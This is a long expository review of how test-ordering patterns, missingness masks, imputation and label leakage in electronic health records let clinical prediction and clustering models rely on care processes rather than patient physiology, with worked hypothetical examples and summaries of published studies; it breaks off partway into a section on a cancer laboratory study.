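# Data-availability shortcuts in clinical prediction models and their effect on patient clustering

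## How health records are made, and what a data-availability shortcut is

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital record of a patient's tests, treatments, diagnoses and notes, kept for care and billing. Researchers also use these records to build clinical prediction models, which estimate the risk that a patient has a condition or will develop it later. For example, a model might run every morning and estimate each ward patient's chance of dying or needing intensive care within a day. Other researchers use the same records to sort patients into clusters, hoping to find subtypes of a disease.

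Both uses rely on health records, where, unlike in a clinical trial, nobody decides in advance what to measure and when. A blood test appears in a record because a clinician saw a reason to order it that day, so its presence is evidence about the patient regardless of the result. A model takes a data-availability shortcut when it uses this kind of evidence (which items are present, how often, and at what times) instead of assessing the clinical state its builders want it to assess.

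### From a suspicion to a code

A hypothetical 71-year-old woman is on a surgical ward, three days after a bowel operation. On Saturday evening a nurse finds her hot and confused. The doctor on call suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and orders a blood culture and a lactate test, whose result often rises in severe illness. The nurse draws the blood forty minutes later. The lactate result arrives within the hour, and on Monday the laboratory reports bacteria in the culture. The patient recovers and goes home. Some days later a coder reads her notes and assigns a diagnosis code for sepsis.

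Most of these steps are recorded. For a laboratory test, *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists an order time, planned and actual collection times, and preliminary and final result times. Data extracts typically keep only the collection time and the final result time, which are often more than a day apart for a positive culture.

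*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a database of patients admitted to a Boston hospital's emergency department or intensive care units between 2008 and 2019. Orders are stored in their own table, with a date and time but little detail. Laboratory results have a specimen number that links all measurements from one sample. Bedside observations in intensive care have one time for when the measurement was relevant and another for when staff validated it. The database holds only the final interpretation of a culture, so it would not include any interim report that reached our patient's doctors on Sunday. Professional coders would assign her diagnosis code after reviewing the signed notes.

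The data have no column for what the doctor suspected, so anyone who reads them later has to infer it from the order. One order may fill many columns, because clinicians usually request laboratory tests in sets, according to *Data quality considerations for evaluating COVID-19 treatments using real world data* (2023). In *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, Sharafoddini, Dubin and colleagues (2019) tracked 36 laboratory tests in an earlier version of the same Boston database. They found that having a bilirubin result correlated at 0.95 or more with having results for three liver enzymes.

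The observation process is the set of decisions and routines that determine which data enter a patient's record, and when. The recording pattern is the pattern this process leaves in the data. Illness explains much of it, but staffing and local custom also affect it. Albu and colleagues describe gaps at weekends, when nurses are short-staffed and chart less, and assessments such as delirium checks that one group of patients gets consistently and another does not.

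Sicker patients do not always have fuller records, either. Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011), in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, sorted 18,715 pneumonia cases into severity classes using recorded findings, and the class that looked healthiest had almost twice the mortality of the next one. This was partly because some patients arrived with severe pneumonia and died in the emergency department before anyone documented much about their symptoms, so their records made them look healthy. The anomaly nearly disappeared once the researchers required a pneumonia diagnosis code and, for inpatients, a discharge summary, which very short admissions did not need. But these requirements also selected patients by how their care was recorded, and they removed about 90% of the cases.

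### The mask, and why values are missing

Four letters keep the pieces apart. S is the patient's clinical state, the actual condition, whether or not anyone has measured it. X is the set of recorded values. R is the mask, a table of ones and zeros in which 1 marks a recorded value and 0 a missing one. Y is the outcome, such as death in hospital. S never appears in the data directly; X and R are what a model gets. Three invented patients show the relation between values and mask:

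| Patient | Sodium | Lactate | Troponin | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 138 | 4.1 | – | 1, 1, 0 |
| B | 141 | – | – | 1, 0, 0 |
| C | – | – | – | 0, 0, 0 |

Some authors, Sharafoddini and colleagues among them, code the mask the other way round, with 1 for missing. The information is the same.

A dash in the table can mean that staff measured the value but it is missing from the record, or that nobody meant to measure it. The second case is common in routine care, and *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (Sisk, Lin and colleagues, 2020) treats it as conceptually different from ordinary missing data. In the paper's example, one patient has a single blood pressure reading, taken when the pressure was at its highest, while another has none because the pressure stayed normal and nobody saw a need to check.

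Statisticians sort the reasons for missing values into three mechanisms, which Donald Rubin formalized in 1976. The mechanisms differ in what the probability of R depends on. X_mis denotes the values that the missing tests would have shown.

- **Missing completely at random:** P(R | X, X_mis) = P(R). The gaps have nothing to do with any value, recorded or not. Sun, Engelhard and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models*, give the example of a backlog in the laboratory that stops some samples from being collected.
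- **Missing at random:** P(R | X, X_mis) = P(R | X). Recorded data fully account for the gaps. Suppose a ward measures lactate in every patient with a charted temperature above 38.5 °C and in nobody else. The temperature column then explains every missing lactate.
- **Missing not at random:** R still depends on X_mis after one has taken X into account. A doctor orders a lactate because a patient looks gray and clammy, and writes neither observation down. The untested patients would have had lower values, and nothing in the record explains the difference.

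The last of these is common in health records. *Promises and pitfalls of electronic health record analysis* (2017) gives two examples from general practice, where smoking status is more likely to be recorded for smokers and body mass index for overweight people. It also notes that the "missing at random" assumption cannot be tested without the missing values. Real datasets usually mix the mechanisms, according to *Prediction Pipeline Selection for Incomplete Clinical Data via Missingness Fingerprints* (2026).

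Sun and colleagues use "informative missingness" as another name for missing not at random. For prediction, it is more useful to define the term broadly, as any missingness that is statistically related to the patient's state or outcome. Rubin's scheme concerns whether the missing values differ from the recorded ones, but the mask can improve predictions even when they do not. On the ward with the temperature rule, the lactates are missing at random, but the patients with a recorded lactate are the feverish ones, so a model without the temperature column could use the mask to find them.

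### Why the mask predicts the outcome

Severe illness makes a clinician more likely to order a test and the patient more likely to die. Whether a test was ordered can therefore predict death, even if the test itself has no effect on survival.

In a hypothetical hospital with 10,000 patients, 1,000 are severely ill. Thirty percent of the severely ill die, as do 2% of the rest, for a total of 480 deaths. Doctors order a lactate test for 80% of the severely ill and 10% of the others. Of the 1,700 patients tested, 258 die (15.2%), compared with 222 of the 8,300 who are not tested (2.7%). Knowing only who was tested, without seeing any results, is therefore enough to identify the group at higher risk of death.

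The usual score for such a prediction is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In the constructed hospital, knowing only whether a patient has a lactate result gives an AUROC of 0.69. Sharafoddini and colleagues found a similar AUROC of 0.68 for 30-day mortality in real intensive care data, using only the presence or absence of tests.

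Suppose the same 10,000 patients were instead admitted to a hospital where lactate is part of the standard admission panel and 95% of patients get the test, whatever their condition. Mortality would be 4.8% both among patients with a result and among those without, so the AUROC of the mask would fall to 0.5. The patients and the relation between their illness and their deaths would be the same, and only the ordering habits would differ. A model trained at the first hospital would also have learned that hospital's ordering habits.

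### Shortcuts and leaks

Machine learning researchers call this sort of failure shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. As a demonstration, the researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned to use location and ignore shape.

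They also describe a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays but performed surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. The model had learned to identify the hospital system with near-perfect accuracy, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and it relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

In both cases, the usual check of training on one random part of the data and testing on the other could not have exposed the problem, because both parts contain the same corners and tokens. In a hospital dataset, both parts also reflect the same ordering habits. A high AUROC on held-out patients from the same hospital is therefore no evidence against a data-availability shortcut.

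Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) argue in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* that calling this cheating is unproductive, because an algorithm has no way to separate patterns of disease from patterns of hospital process. Human experts use process information too. A radiologist, for example, wants to know who ordered the film and why. Sisk and colleagues go further and recommend that modelers consider exploiting such patterns. They have a point, so whether a pattern counts as a shortcut depends on the model's purpose. The mask is fair evidence for ranking patients at one hospital whose practices don't change. But a model that relies on a doctor's own order is of little help in alerting that doctor to something they have missed.

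The recording pattern often reflects illness. Sisk and colleagues show two intensive care patients, one with many more glucose measurements than the other, probably because that patient's glucose was much higher and more variable. The number of measurements is then a real but indirect sign of illness, and it remains one for as long as clinicians keep responding to high glucose in the same way.

In other cases, the pattern of missing data reflects only the care process. Albu and colleagues note that hospitals often introduce record software ward by ward, which leaves some columns empty for years in the wards that get it late. These gaps contain no information about a patient's physical condition, but they can still help a model predict deaths if the late wards happen to have more of them, just as the metal token helped a model predict pneumonia.

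Leakage is a different fault. Lasko and colleagues define an information leak as the unintended presence in training data of information that would not be there when the model is in use. Diagnosis codes are the standard example. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) imagine a patient who arrives with unspecified abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock and dies after a cardiac arrest. On the first day the record lists only the pain. After discharge it holds all the codes, so a model that uses them is predicting the death from codes assigned after it happened. Using only the codes from 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV, the researchers predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.976, and cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the most influential codes. They also reviewed 92 published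 models that predicted events within the same admission and found that 37 used that admission's codes.

Timestamps can also leak future information. If a researcher files the surgical patient's positive culture under the time of the blood draw, the model has Monday's result on Saturday night. Backdated entries cause a similar problem. Lasko and colleagues describe a less obvious version, in which the researcher cuts the records of septic patients at the onset of sepsis but keeps the whole stay for everyone else. Time since admission, or an event typical of the days before discharge, then reveals the label.

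A model that depends on ordering habits may work until the habits change, but one that depends on a leak fails on its first day of use, even at the hospital that supplied the data, because the leaked information does not exist yet. A single feature can have both problems. Superficial injury to the cornea was among the most important codes in one of Ramadan and colleagues' models. The code arrives too late to be used for prediction. It may also have marked patients whose doctors had time for minor complaints, since Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document these when a patient is stable.

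### Clusters without an answer key

Clustering starts from the same tables but has no Y. The aim is to divide patients so that those within a group resemble one another. K-means, a widely used method, treats each patient as a point whose coordinates are that patient's values, usually rescaled so that no single test dominates, and works as follows:

1. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, k, and the program picks k starting centers, for instance k random patients.
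2. The program assigns every patient to the nearest center.
3. It moves each center to the average of the patients assigned to it.
4. It repeats the assignment and the move until no patient changes cluster.

Each round lowers the total squared distance between patients and their centers or leaves it unchanged. The procedure ends with a division that is good by that measure but not always the best, and different starting centers can give different clusters.

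A patient whose lactate was not measured cannot be placed on a lactate axis. *Refining empiric subgroups of pediatric sepsis using machine-learning techniques on observational data* (2023) observes that most clustering methods assume complete data. Researchers therefore either drop patients with missing values or use imputation, filling the gaps with estimates or fixed values. They can also cluster embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that a trained model computes from a patient's record and uses to make a prediction. Patients whom the model handles similarly tend to have similar embeddings, whatever the reason.

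Researchers can compute an AUROC for a mortality model by comparing its predictions with which patients died. They cannot do this for clusters, because the record has no column for a patient's true cluster. K-means will also return k clusters from any table with enough distinct patients, even one of random noise. Researchers can check whether the clusters are compact and whether they reappear in a new sample of patients from the same hospital, but a division between heavily tested and lightly tested patients can pass both checks.

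## How recording patterns get into a prediction model

Some developers deliberately include the recording pattern in their models. Sisk and colleagues reviewed 36 articles on prediction from informatively recorded data, and 24 of them used missing-value indicators or summaries of the measurement process as predictors. The pattern also enters models unintentionally, through the length of the input or the values used to fill in missing data.

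In a smaller version of the constructed hospital, severe illness is more common, affecting 200 of 1,000 patients. Thirty percent of the severely ill die, as do 2.5% of the other 800, and death depends only on severity. Doctors again order a lactate test for 80% of the severely ill and 10% of the rest. Of the 240 patients with an order, 50 die, and of the 760 without one, 30 die. The risk of death is therefore 20.8% with an order and 3.9% without, before anyone reads a lactate value.

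### Indicators, counts and time gaps

To use missing-value indicators, a builder adds columns of the mask to the model's ordinary inputs. Most models need a number in every cell, so the builder also fills the gaps, and the indicators mark which numbers are real. A logistic regression that predicts death from lactate and blood pressure then has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + β₁ · lactate + β₂ · blood pressure + γ · R

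where R is 1 for patients with a lactate result. The model adds γ to the log-odds of every tested patient, whatever the result was. If R were the only input in the constructed hospital, γ would come out at about 1.86, meaning that the odds of death are 6.4 times as high for a tested patient as for an untested one.

Van Ness and Halpin-Gregorio (2022), in *The Missing Indicator Method*, show that adding missingness indicators to a model improves its predictions when missingness is informative. When it is not, the indicators do not harm linear models given enough data, although a large number of useless indicators can cause overfitting.

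For a categorical variable, "missing" can become one more category. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) does this with ten measures of long-term bodily stress, each categorized as healthy, unhealthy or missing. Triglycerides and cholesterol come from the same blood test, and their indicators for missing values were redundant, so the researchers left one out without losing any information.

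Counts carry more information than indicators because they distinguish a patient with one lactate result from a patient with six. Sisk and colleagues give the example of counting bilirubin measurements over the first 24 hours in intensive care. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2026) uses running counts, missing rates and recent measurement frequency. It also uses a feature that summarizes how recently and how densely staff wrote notes, regardless of their content. The paper reports higher hospital mortality among more intensively monitored patients in MIMIC-IV.

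A summary value that looks purely clinical can also reflect the number of measurements. The highest of twelve blood pressure readings will tend to exceed the highest of two, even if the two patients' blood pressure varies in the same way. A model that uses the day's maximum as an input therefore gets some information about how often a nurse took a reading.

The time since the last measurement is another common input. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values* (Che, Purushotham and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with a short series in which one variable is measured at times 0.1 and 0.6 and then not again until 3.1. The interval is 1.0, 1.6 and 1.9 at the three time points in between, and 2.5 when the new value arrives. A doctor who repeats a lactate test after two hours is probably more worried than one who waits until morning, and the interval reflects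 this whatever the results are.

### Sequence length and padding

Many current models process a record as a sequence of events, much as a language model processes words. A test that nobody ordered does not appear in the sequence, so there are no empty cells and no mask is needed, but heavily tested patients have longer sequences. In the data that *X-FEMR* (2026) uses to study predictions of long stays and intensive care transfers, the sequences range from 6 to 7,888 events, with an average of about 2,400.

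Software usually processes patients in batches of equal-length sequences, so it pads short sequences with filler and cuts long ones. At a fixed length, the amount of filler depends only on the number of real events. Developers can add an attention mask to stop the network from using the filler, but the position numbers of the real events may still reveal the record's length.

The evidence that padding affects predictions comes from outside medicine. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) trained GPT-2 language models to classify texts, then varied only the padded width. The predicted class changed in 11,780 of 29,463 evaluations (40%). Renumbering the real words so that padding no longer shifted their positions removed all but one of these changes, but five of the fifteen models then gave the same answer for every text. The experiment shows that padding can change a prediction, but it does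 not establish that clinical models use padding to predict outcomes.

The choice of values used to fill missing entries also matters. *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?* (2026), a paper on computer network traffic, notes that padding a short sequence with copies of its last entry makes the repetition a very strong feature for the model. Hospital data acquire similar repetitions whenever a model builder carries the last result forward.

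Time gaps can also enter a model through position numbers. *Representation Before Training* (2026) describes models of hospital stays that leave out the tokens for elapsed time and instead number positions in 30-second steps since admission. Leaving out the tokens shortens the median first-day record from 93 to 83 tokens, but the position numbers still encode every gap. Adding time tokens takes up input space, and in *CEHR-BERT* (2021), an earlier model of this type, they pushed some patients' early records out of the input. The amount of history such a model receives depends partly on how often staff recorded data about the patient.

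If the builder does not cut the sequence off at the moment of prediction, the sequence's length also reflects the rest of the stay. This leak is related to the use of follow-up time as a clue. Length of stay can also be included directly as an input column. An audit in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) found that the inputs to an earlier version of a mortality model included total time in intensive care, which is not known until discharge.

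### What imputation leaves behind

Suppose the builder in the constructed hospital deletes the indicator column and fills the 760 missing lactates with the mean of the 240 recorded ones, say 2.74. The laboratory reports lactate to one decimal place, so no real result equals 2.74. A decision tree can therefore recreate the deleted column with two cuts, above 2.7 and below 2.8, which isolate the 760 untested patients. Their mortality is 3.9%.

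Filling missing results with a value that also occurs naturally, such as 1.8, is little better. If 760 untested patients are assigned 1.8 and ten tested patients have a genuine 1.8, then 760 of the 770 patients with that value were not tested. A model can still use this pattern, even though it cannot distinguish an imputed value from an observed one in a single cell, as Che and colleagues point out.

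Imputation also reduces variance. With mean filling, the lactate column in the constructed hospital keeps 24% of the variance of the recorded results, because three quarters of its entries equal the mean. Within one patient's record, carrying a single result forward for a day produces a flat line where hourly results would vary. A model that uses the day's variability as an input can learn to treat the flat line as a sign of stability, or as a sign that nobody retested the patient.

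A more careful builder might estimate each missing lactate from the patient's other results. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, explain geometrically why even these estimates can be detected. With three tests, each patient is a point in three-dimensional space, and patients with complete data can lie anywhere in it. If one test is missing and a formula computes it from the other two, the patient must lie on a surface. With two tests missing, the surface becomes a curve, and with all three missing, a single point. For almost any choice of formulas, the surfaces for different missing tests meet only in thin intersections, so one can nearly always tell from a patient's position which values were missing.

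Le Morvan and colleagues use this to prove that a sufficiently flexible model trained on imputed data can, given enough training data, predict as well as the best possible model that uses both the recorded values and the mask. The result holds for all three of Rubin's mechanisms. This is reassuring for accuracy, but it also means that deleting the mask may do little to keep ordering habits out of the model.

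The proof assumes continuous measurements, unlimited data and a smooth formula for filling each gap, so it does not cover methods that use random draws. The best prediction function may also jump from one surface to the next. Learning those jumps can take a very large number of patients, so in practice a model may recover only part of the mask.

Dropping lactate from the data altogether does not help much either. Doctors order tests in sets, so other columns will have gaps for nearly the same patients. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) add in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that removing orders is not enough, since a suspicion may also prompt staff to measure vital signs. The counts, time gaps and sequence lengths of those measurements remain in the data.

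*Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) tested three methods for predicting bloodstream infections from central lines (catheters placed in large veins). Each method performed similarly with and without missing-value indicators. This is consistent with the models recovering the recording pattern in another way, but the indicators may also have had little to add.

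### Networks that take in the mask directly

Che and colleagues' model, GRU-D, was one of the early attempts to build the recording pattern into a network's design. It is a recurrent network, which processes a time series step by step and keeps a running summary called the hidden state. When a value is missing, GRU-D starts from the last recorded one and moves it toward the average for that variable as time passes:

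filled value = g · last value + (1 − g) · average, with g = exp(−max(0, w · d + b))

Here d is the time since the last measurement, and the network learns w and b for each variable. Suppose w is 0.1 per hour, b is zero, a patient's last lactate was 4.0, and the average is 2.0. After seven hours, g is about 0.5 and the filled value is 3.0. After a day, g has fallen to 0.09 and the filled value to 2.2.

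The network shrinks its hidden state in a similar way, so old information fades there too. It also feeds the mask into the equations that control how much of the hidden state is kept and how much is replaced. The recording pattern affects the filled-in values, the hidden state and how that state is updated at every step.

On intensive care data with 33 variables, the learned decay was nearly constant over time for most variables but strong for a few, including weight, temperature and arterial pH. Che and colleagues take this to mean that the model relied less on old values of those few variables. The decay curves show how the network treats old values, but they don't measure how much of its accuracy comes from gaps in the data.

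Newer designs keep these inputs and add to them. Liang and colleagues extend GRU-D with the counts and frequencies described above. *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series* (Mehdizavareh, Santangelo and colleagues, 2026) uses a transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of its input to one another, to predict laboratory values rather than outcomes such as death. The data form a grid of 13 tests in four-hour blocks, with zeros for the missing values. For each cell, the network receives the mask, the time since the last result, the number of visible results for that test, and a summary of the mask in nearby blocks. Mehdizavareh and colleagues include these inputs because they regard the decision to order a test as informative.

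STraTS represents each measurement by its time, variable and value, so a test that no one ordered leaves no entry. DuETT hides part of the data during training and learns to reconstruct both the values and whether a measurement took place, so it is trained directly to predict what staff record. AID-MAE is a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in entries that the researchers have hidden, and it distinguishes these from entries that were already missing.

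Language models can also receive recording patterns as input. *Mind the Missing* (Kwon, Yoon and Lee, 2025) introduces VITAL, which converts vital signs into a form that a pretrained language model can process and marks gaps in them with text. For a laboratory test that the patient did not have, VITAL uses a learned "Not measured" token. This token is probably more informative about the doctor's thinking than the text markers are, because a doctor has to order a lactate test, whereas bedside monitors record vital signs automatically.

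### What average error rewards

Builders usually train a model by adjusting it to reduce its average error on past patients. One common measure of error is the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting death as 1 and survival as 0. The constructed hospital gives these averages for the best predictions from three kinds of information:

| Information used | Predicted risk | Average squared error |
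|---|---|---|
| None | 8% for everyone | 0.0736 |
| Whether doctors ordered lactate | 20.8% or 3.9% | 0.0684 |
| True severity | 30% or 2.5% | 0.0615 |

The doctor's order alone provides 43% of the improvement that perfect knowledge of severity would. A reduction in error counts the same in the calculation whether it comes from the doctor's decision or the patient's physiology.

If the inputs included severity itself, the test order would add nothing to the prediction, because 30% of severely ill patients die whether or not a test is ordered. But real records contain only imperfect signs of severity, and the doctor who saw the patient may have noticed something that was not recorded. As long as the test order reflects some of this missing information, the best possible predictor will use it.

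Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. They consider a clinician who is either concerned about a patient or not, and an order that depends on that concern and on the model's other inputs. Among patients who are alike on those other inputs, the difference in ordering rates between patients with and without the outcome is the product of two quantities:

1. how much more often clinicians are concerned about patients who have the outcome;
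2. how much more often they place the order when they are concerned.

If either is zero, the order carries no extra information. For a test that every patient gets on admission, the second is zero. If both are above zero for some patients, the order lowers the best achievable error, measured by logarithmic loss, a standard score. Any model that comes close enough to that best error must then depend on the order, and how close is enough depends on how much information the order adds.

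Their proof also implies that if the order adds no information about the outcome beyond the doctor's concern and the other inputs, the model's prediction adds none either. This is a problem for anyone hoping the model will outdo the doctor. Yang and colleagues accept that passing on existing judgment can be useful. A nurse on the next shift might well want to know that a colleague was worried.

### Why networks favor simple features

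A model would use the test order because doing so reduces its average error. Experiments on neural networks suggest that some rely on a simple clue more than its predictive value warrants. None of these experiments used clinical records, so applying their results to the missingness mask is an inference.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained networks on artificial datasets with two classes. In one dataset, a single threshold on the first feature separated the classes perfectly. The other features could separate them just as well, but only with several thresholds, because the classes alternated in bands. The networks relied entirely on the first feature. Their performance fell to chance when the researchers scrambled that feature and stayed the same when they scrambled all the others. This reliance persisted even when added noise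 limited the first feature to 95% accuracy, while the banded features could still reach 100%.

It may be easier for a network to learn that potassium was measured than to learn what the result means. A mask column, which records whether a test was done, needs only one threshold to separate tested from untested patients. The potassium level needs two, because very low and very high levels are both dangerous and the range between them is safe.

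*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) varied how well a feature predicts and how easily a network can extract it. The paper calls the second property "availability", which is unrelated to whether data exist. In one test, the main feature indicated the right class 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and deeper networks relied on it even more. Linear models were relatively unbiased. If this carries over to health records, a logistic regression would still use the mask, but roughly in proportion to how well it predicts the outcome.

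In Hermann and colleagues' framework, copying a feature into many inputs is one way to strengthen its signal. Laboratory panels strengthen the mask's signal in this way, because the tests in a panel tend to be recorded or missing together.

The preference for simple solutions may not be limited to gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its error. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar bias in image networks and cites work in which other training methods also tended to produce simple solutions.

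More data can change which feature a network uses. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. This description includes the model itself and the bits needed to correct its errors, and only the second part grows with the number of examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model of physiology takes 5,000 more bits to describe than a model of ordering habits, but needs half a bit less per patient to correct its errors. The physiology model then gives the shorter total description once there are more than 10,000 patients.

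They tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, which the networks had to sort into small and large numbers. With few images, networks relied on a misleading color, and with more they switched to the shape of the digit. In another version, each group of images had its own set of small watermarks, and networks with enough data stopped using shape and memorized the watermarks instead. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across the configurations tested.

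A very large dataset from many hospitals might have a similar effect, by giving a network enough examples to learn each hospital's ordering habits. But the theory assumes that the competing features do not overlap, and a lactate order overlaps with a lactate result. In the constructed hospital, a larger sample would not remove the order from the model, because without a better measure of severity, the best predictor uses the order at any sample size.

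## How well recording patterns predict on their own

The hospital example uses invented numbers to show how a test order can predict death. To measure this effect in real records, researchers have to separate the recording pattern from the recorded values, for example by giving one model only the times of tests and another only the results.

Sicker patients had more data in *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014), a study of 10,000 patients who had anesthesia at three New York hospitals. Anesthesia providers rated how sick each patient was, partly by examining them. Most severity scores draw on the record itself, so a patient with more entries can look sicker for that reason alone. Ratings in the sample ran from class 1, a healthy patient, to class 4, a patient whose disease is a constant threat to life. After adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and type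 of admission, class 4 patients had 5.05 times as many days with at least one laboratory result in the previous year as class 1 patients, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders.

Women with uncomplicated pregnancies and living organ donors did not fit the pattern. They made up 18% of the sample and nearly all were in class 1 or 2, yet they averaged 6.5 days with laboratory results, compared with 3.4 for everyone else. A large amount of data is therefore a sign of illness only when illness is the reason for collecting it. Hripcsak and colleagues' pneumonia patients were the reverse case, because they were severely ill but died before much was recorded.

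### Timing against results

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) compared how well the timing of laboratory tests and their results predict survival. They used 272 tests and the records of 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals within one year. For each patient and test, they picked one result at random, along with the previous result of the same test if there was one. They predicted whether the patient would be alive three years after the end of that year. Every model included the patient's age, sex and race. Some added the result and any flag marking it as high or low, some added the hour, the weekday and the time since the previous test, and some added all of these.

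The timing of a white blood cell count helps predict survival. Among patients tested at 4 p.m., 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count and 91.4% of those with a high count survived, compared with only 85.4% of patients with a normal count at 4 a.m. Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. The interval between tests made an even larger difference. Survival was 78.9% for patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test, but above 95% for those with an abnormal count after a gap of at least a year.

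For 210 of the tests, enough patients had two results to build models that included the interval between them. Timing, results or both improved the prediction for 174 of these tests, and timing was more accurate than the results for 118 of the 174 (68%). The interval was the best single predictor more often than any other variable. When Agniel and colleagues used only one result per patient, and so had no interval, the value was the best single predictor for 106 of 248 tests and the hour of the day for 104.

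Whether a patient's record contained a test at all also predicted survival for 233 of the 272 tests. For most of these tests, patients who had the test were more likely to die, but for 22 they were less likely to. Those 22 included cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen, which the two hospitals typically ordered at routine checkups.

These deliberately crude models each use a single type of test. A real prediction model would combine many results, which might weaken the case for timing. The hour of a test also helps to distinguish inpatients from outpatients, and accounting for this explained some, but not all, of the hour's relation to survival. Because some blood values rise and fall over the day, the hour may also partly reflect biology.

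### Missing tests and counts in intensive care

Sharafoddini and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.68 using logistic regression on missing-test indicators. Across all the models they tried, the indicators alone averaged about 0.60, slightly below the 0.64 for SAPS II, a standard severity score for intensive care. Adding the indicators to SAPS II raised the average to 0.73, so they contained predictive information that the score did not.

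They also let a selection method choose among values and indicators, separately for each of the first three days. Indicators made up more than 40% of the chosen predictors on the first day and at least 60% on the third. They attribute this increase to doctors becoming more selective after the first day, when care follows a protocol and everyone gets much the same tests. This is plausible, but the number of indicators chosen does not measure how much they contribute. The patients also differed between the days, since fewer than half of those present on day one were still in intensive care on day three.

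Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias in Critical Care Data*, made a cleaner comparison with the same Boston database. Every 12 hours, they predicted which of 23,426 patients would die in intensive care within the next 12 hours. A model using baseline characteristics, vital signs and laboratory results had an AUROC of 0.85. A model using only the number of measurements and the number of hours without any had an AUROC of 0.76. Using both sets of inputs gave an AUROC of 0.86.

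The number of readings can reflect a patient's age, race and ethnicity as well as a clinician's level of concern. After adjusting for severity of illness and other characteristics, Shi and colleagues found that patients over 65 had an average of 12.2 temperature readings on the first day, compared with 9.7 for patients aged 18 to 30. White patients had an average of 34.2 blood pressure readings, Black patients 32.8 and Hispanic patients 32.4. Counts alone can therefore give a model a little information about a patient's age, which itself predicts death.

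### Billing data from 973 hospitals

The largest study of this kind, *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021), analyzed 42.9 million stays of more than one day at 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. Its billing data listed what staff did and used, such as two blood cultures, a chest X-ray or a dose of aspirin, but contained no test results, vital signs or notes. A recurrent neural network received the charges from the first calendar day, along with the patient's demographics and details of the admission.

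Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues compared it with a published model that had used full records, including results and notes:

| Outcome | First-day charges | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The paper describes the charges model as only modestly worse, which is fair for readmission but less so for death. In predicting death, the charges model puts 11 of every 100 pairs of patients in the wrong order, more than twice as many as the other model. However, the charges model could have much less data. If a patient arrived at 11:30 p.m., it had half an hour of data, whereas the other model always had 24 hours. The two models were also tested on different patients, because the other model's results came from two hospitals outside this dataset.

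The charges are also not a pure recording pattern, because a charge for a drug is evidence of a treatment, which may itself change the outcome. Age and type of admission predict death without test orders, and models with only such basic details already captured most of the predictive signal. The study does show that a model can predict well from clinicians' actions and basic patient details, without any measurements of the patient's body.

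The same action can mean different things in different patients. When Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested their general model on heart attack patients alone, it did worse than a model trained only on such patients. An order for troponin, a blood test for heart damage, is a warning sign among hospital patients as a whole but routine for those already known to be having a heart attack. The researchers also note that if a doctor orders a test on a suspicion and the result is normal, the doctor may drop the suspicion while the model's predicted risk stays high because of the order.

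### Hiding which tests doctors ordered

A developer can also try to keep the choice of tests out of the model and then measure what the rest of the recording pattern predicts. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, did this with data from 3,905 patients treated at a Munich hospital for ovarian cancer or multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Their transformer uses 10 to 30 days of results on 39 routine tests to predict which of 162 diagnoses, including kidney disease, infections and death, will newly appear in the patient's record over the next two years. Training, validation and testing used about 2.8 million results in total.

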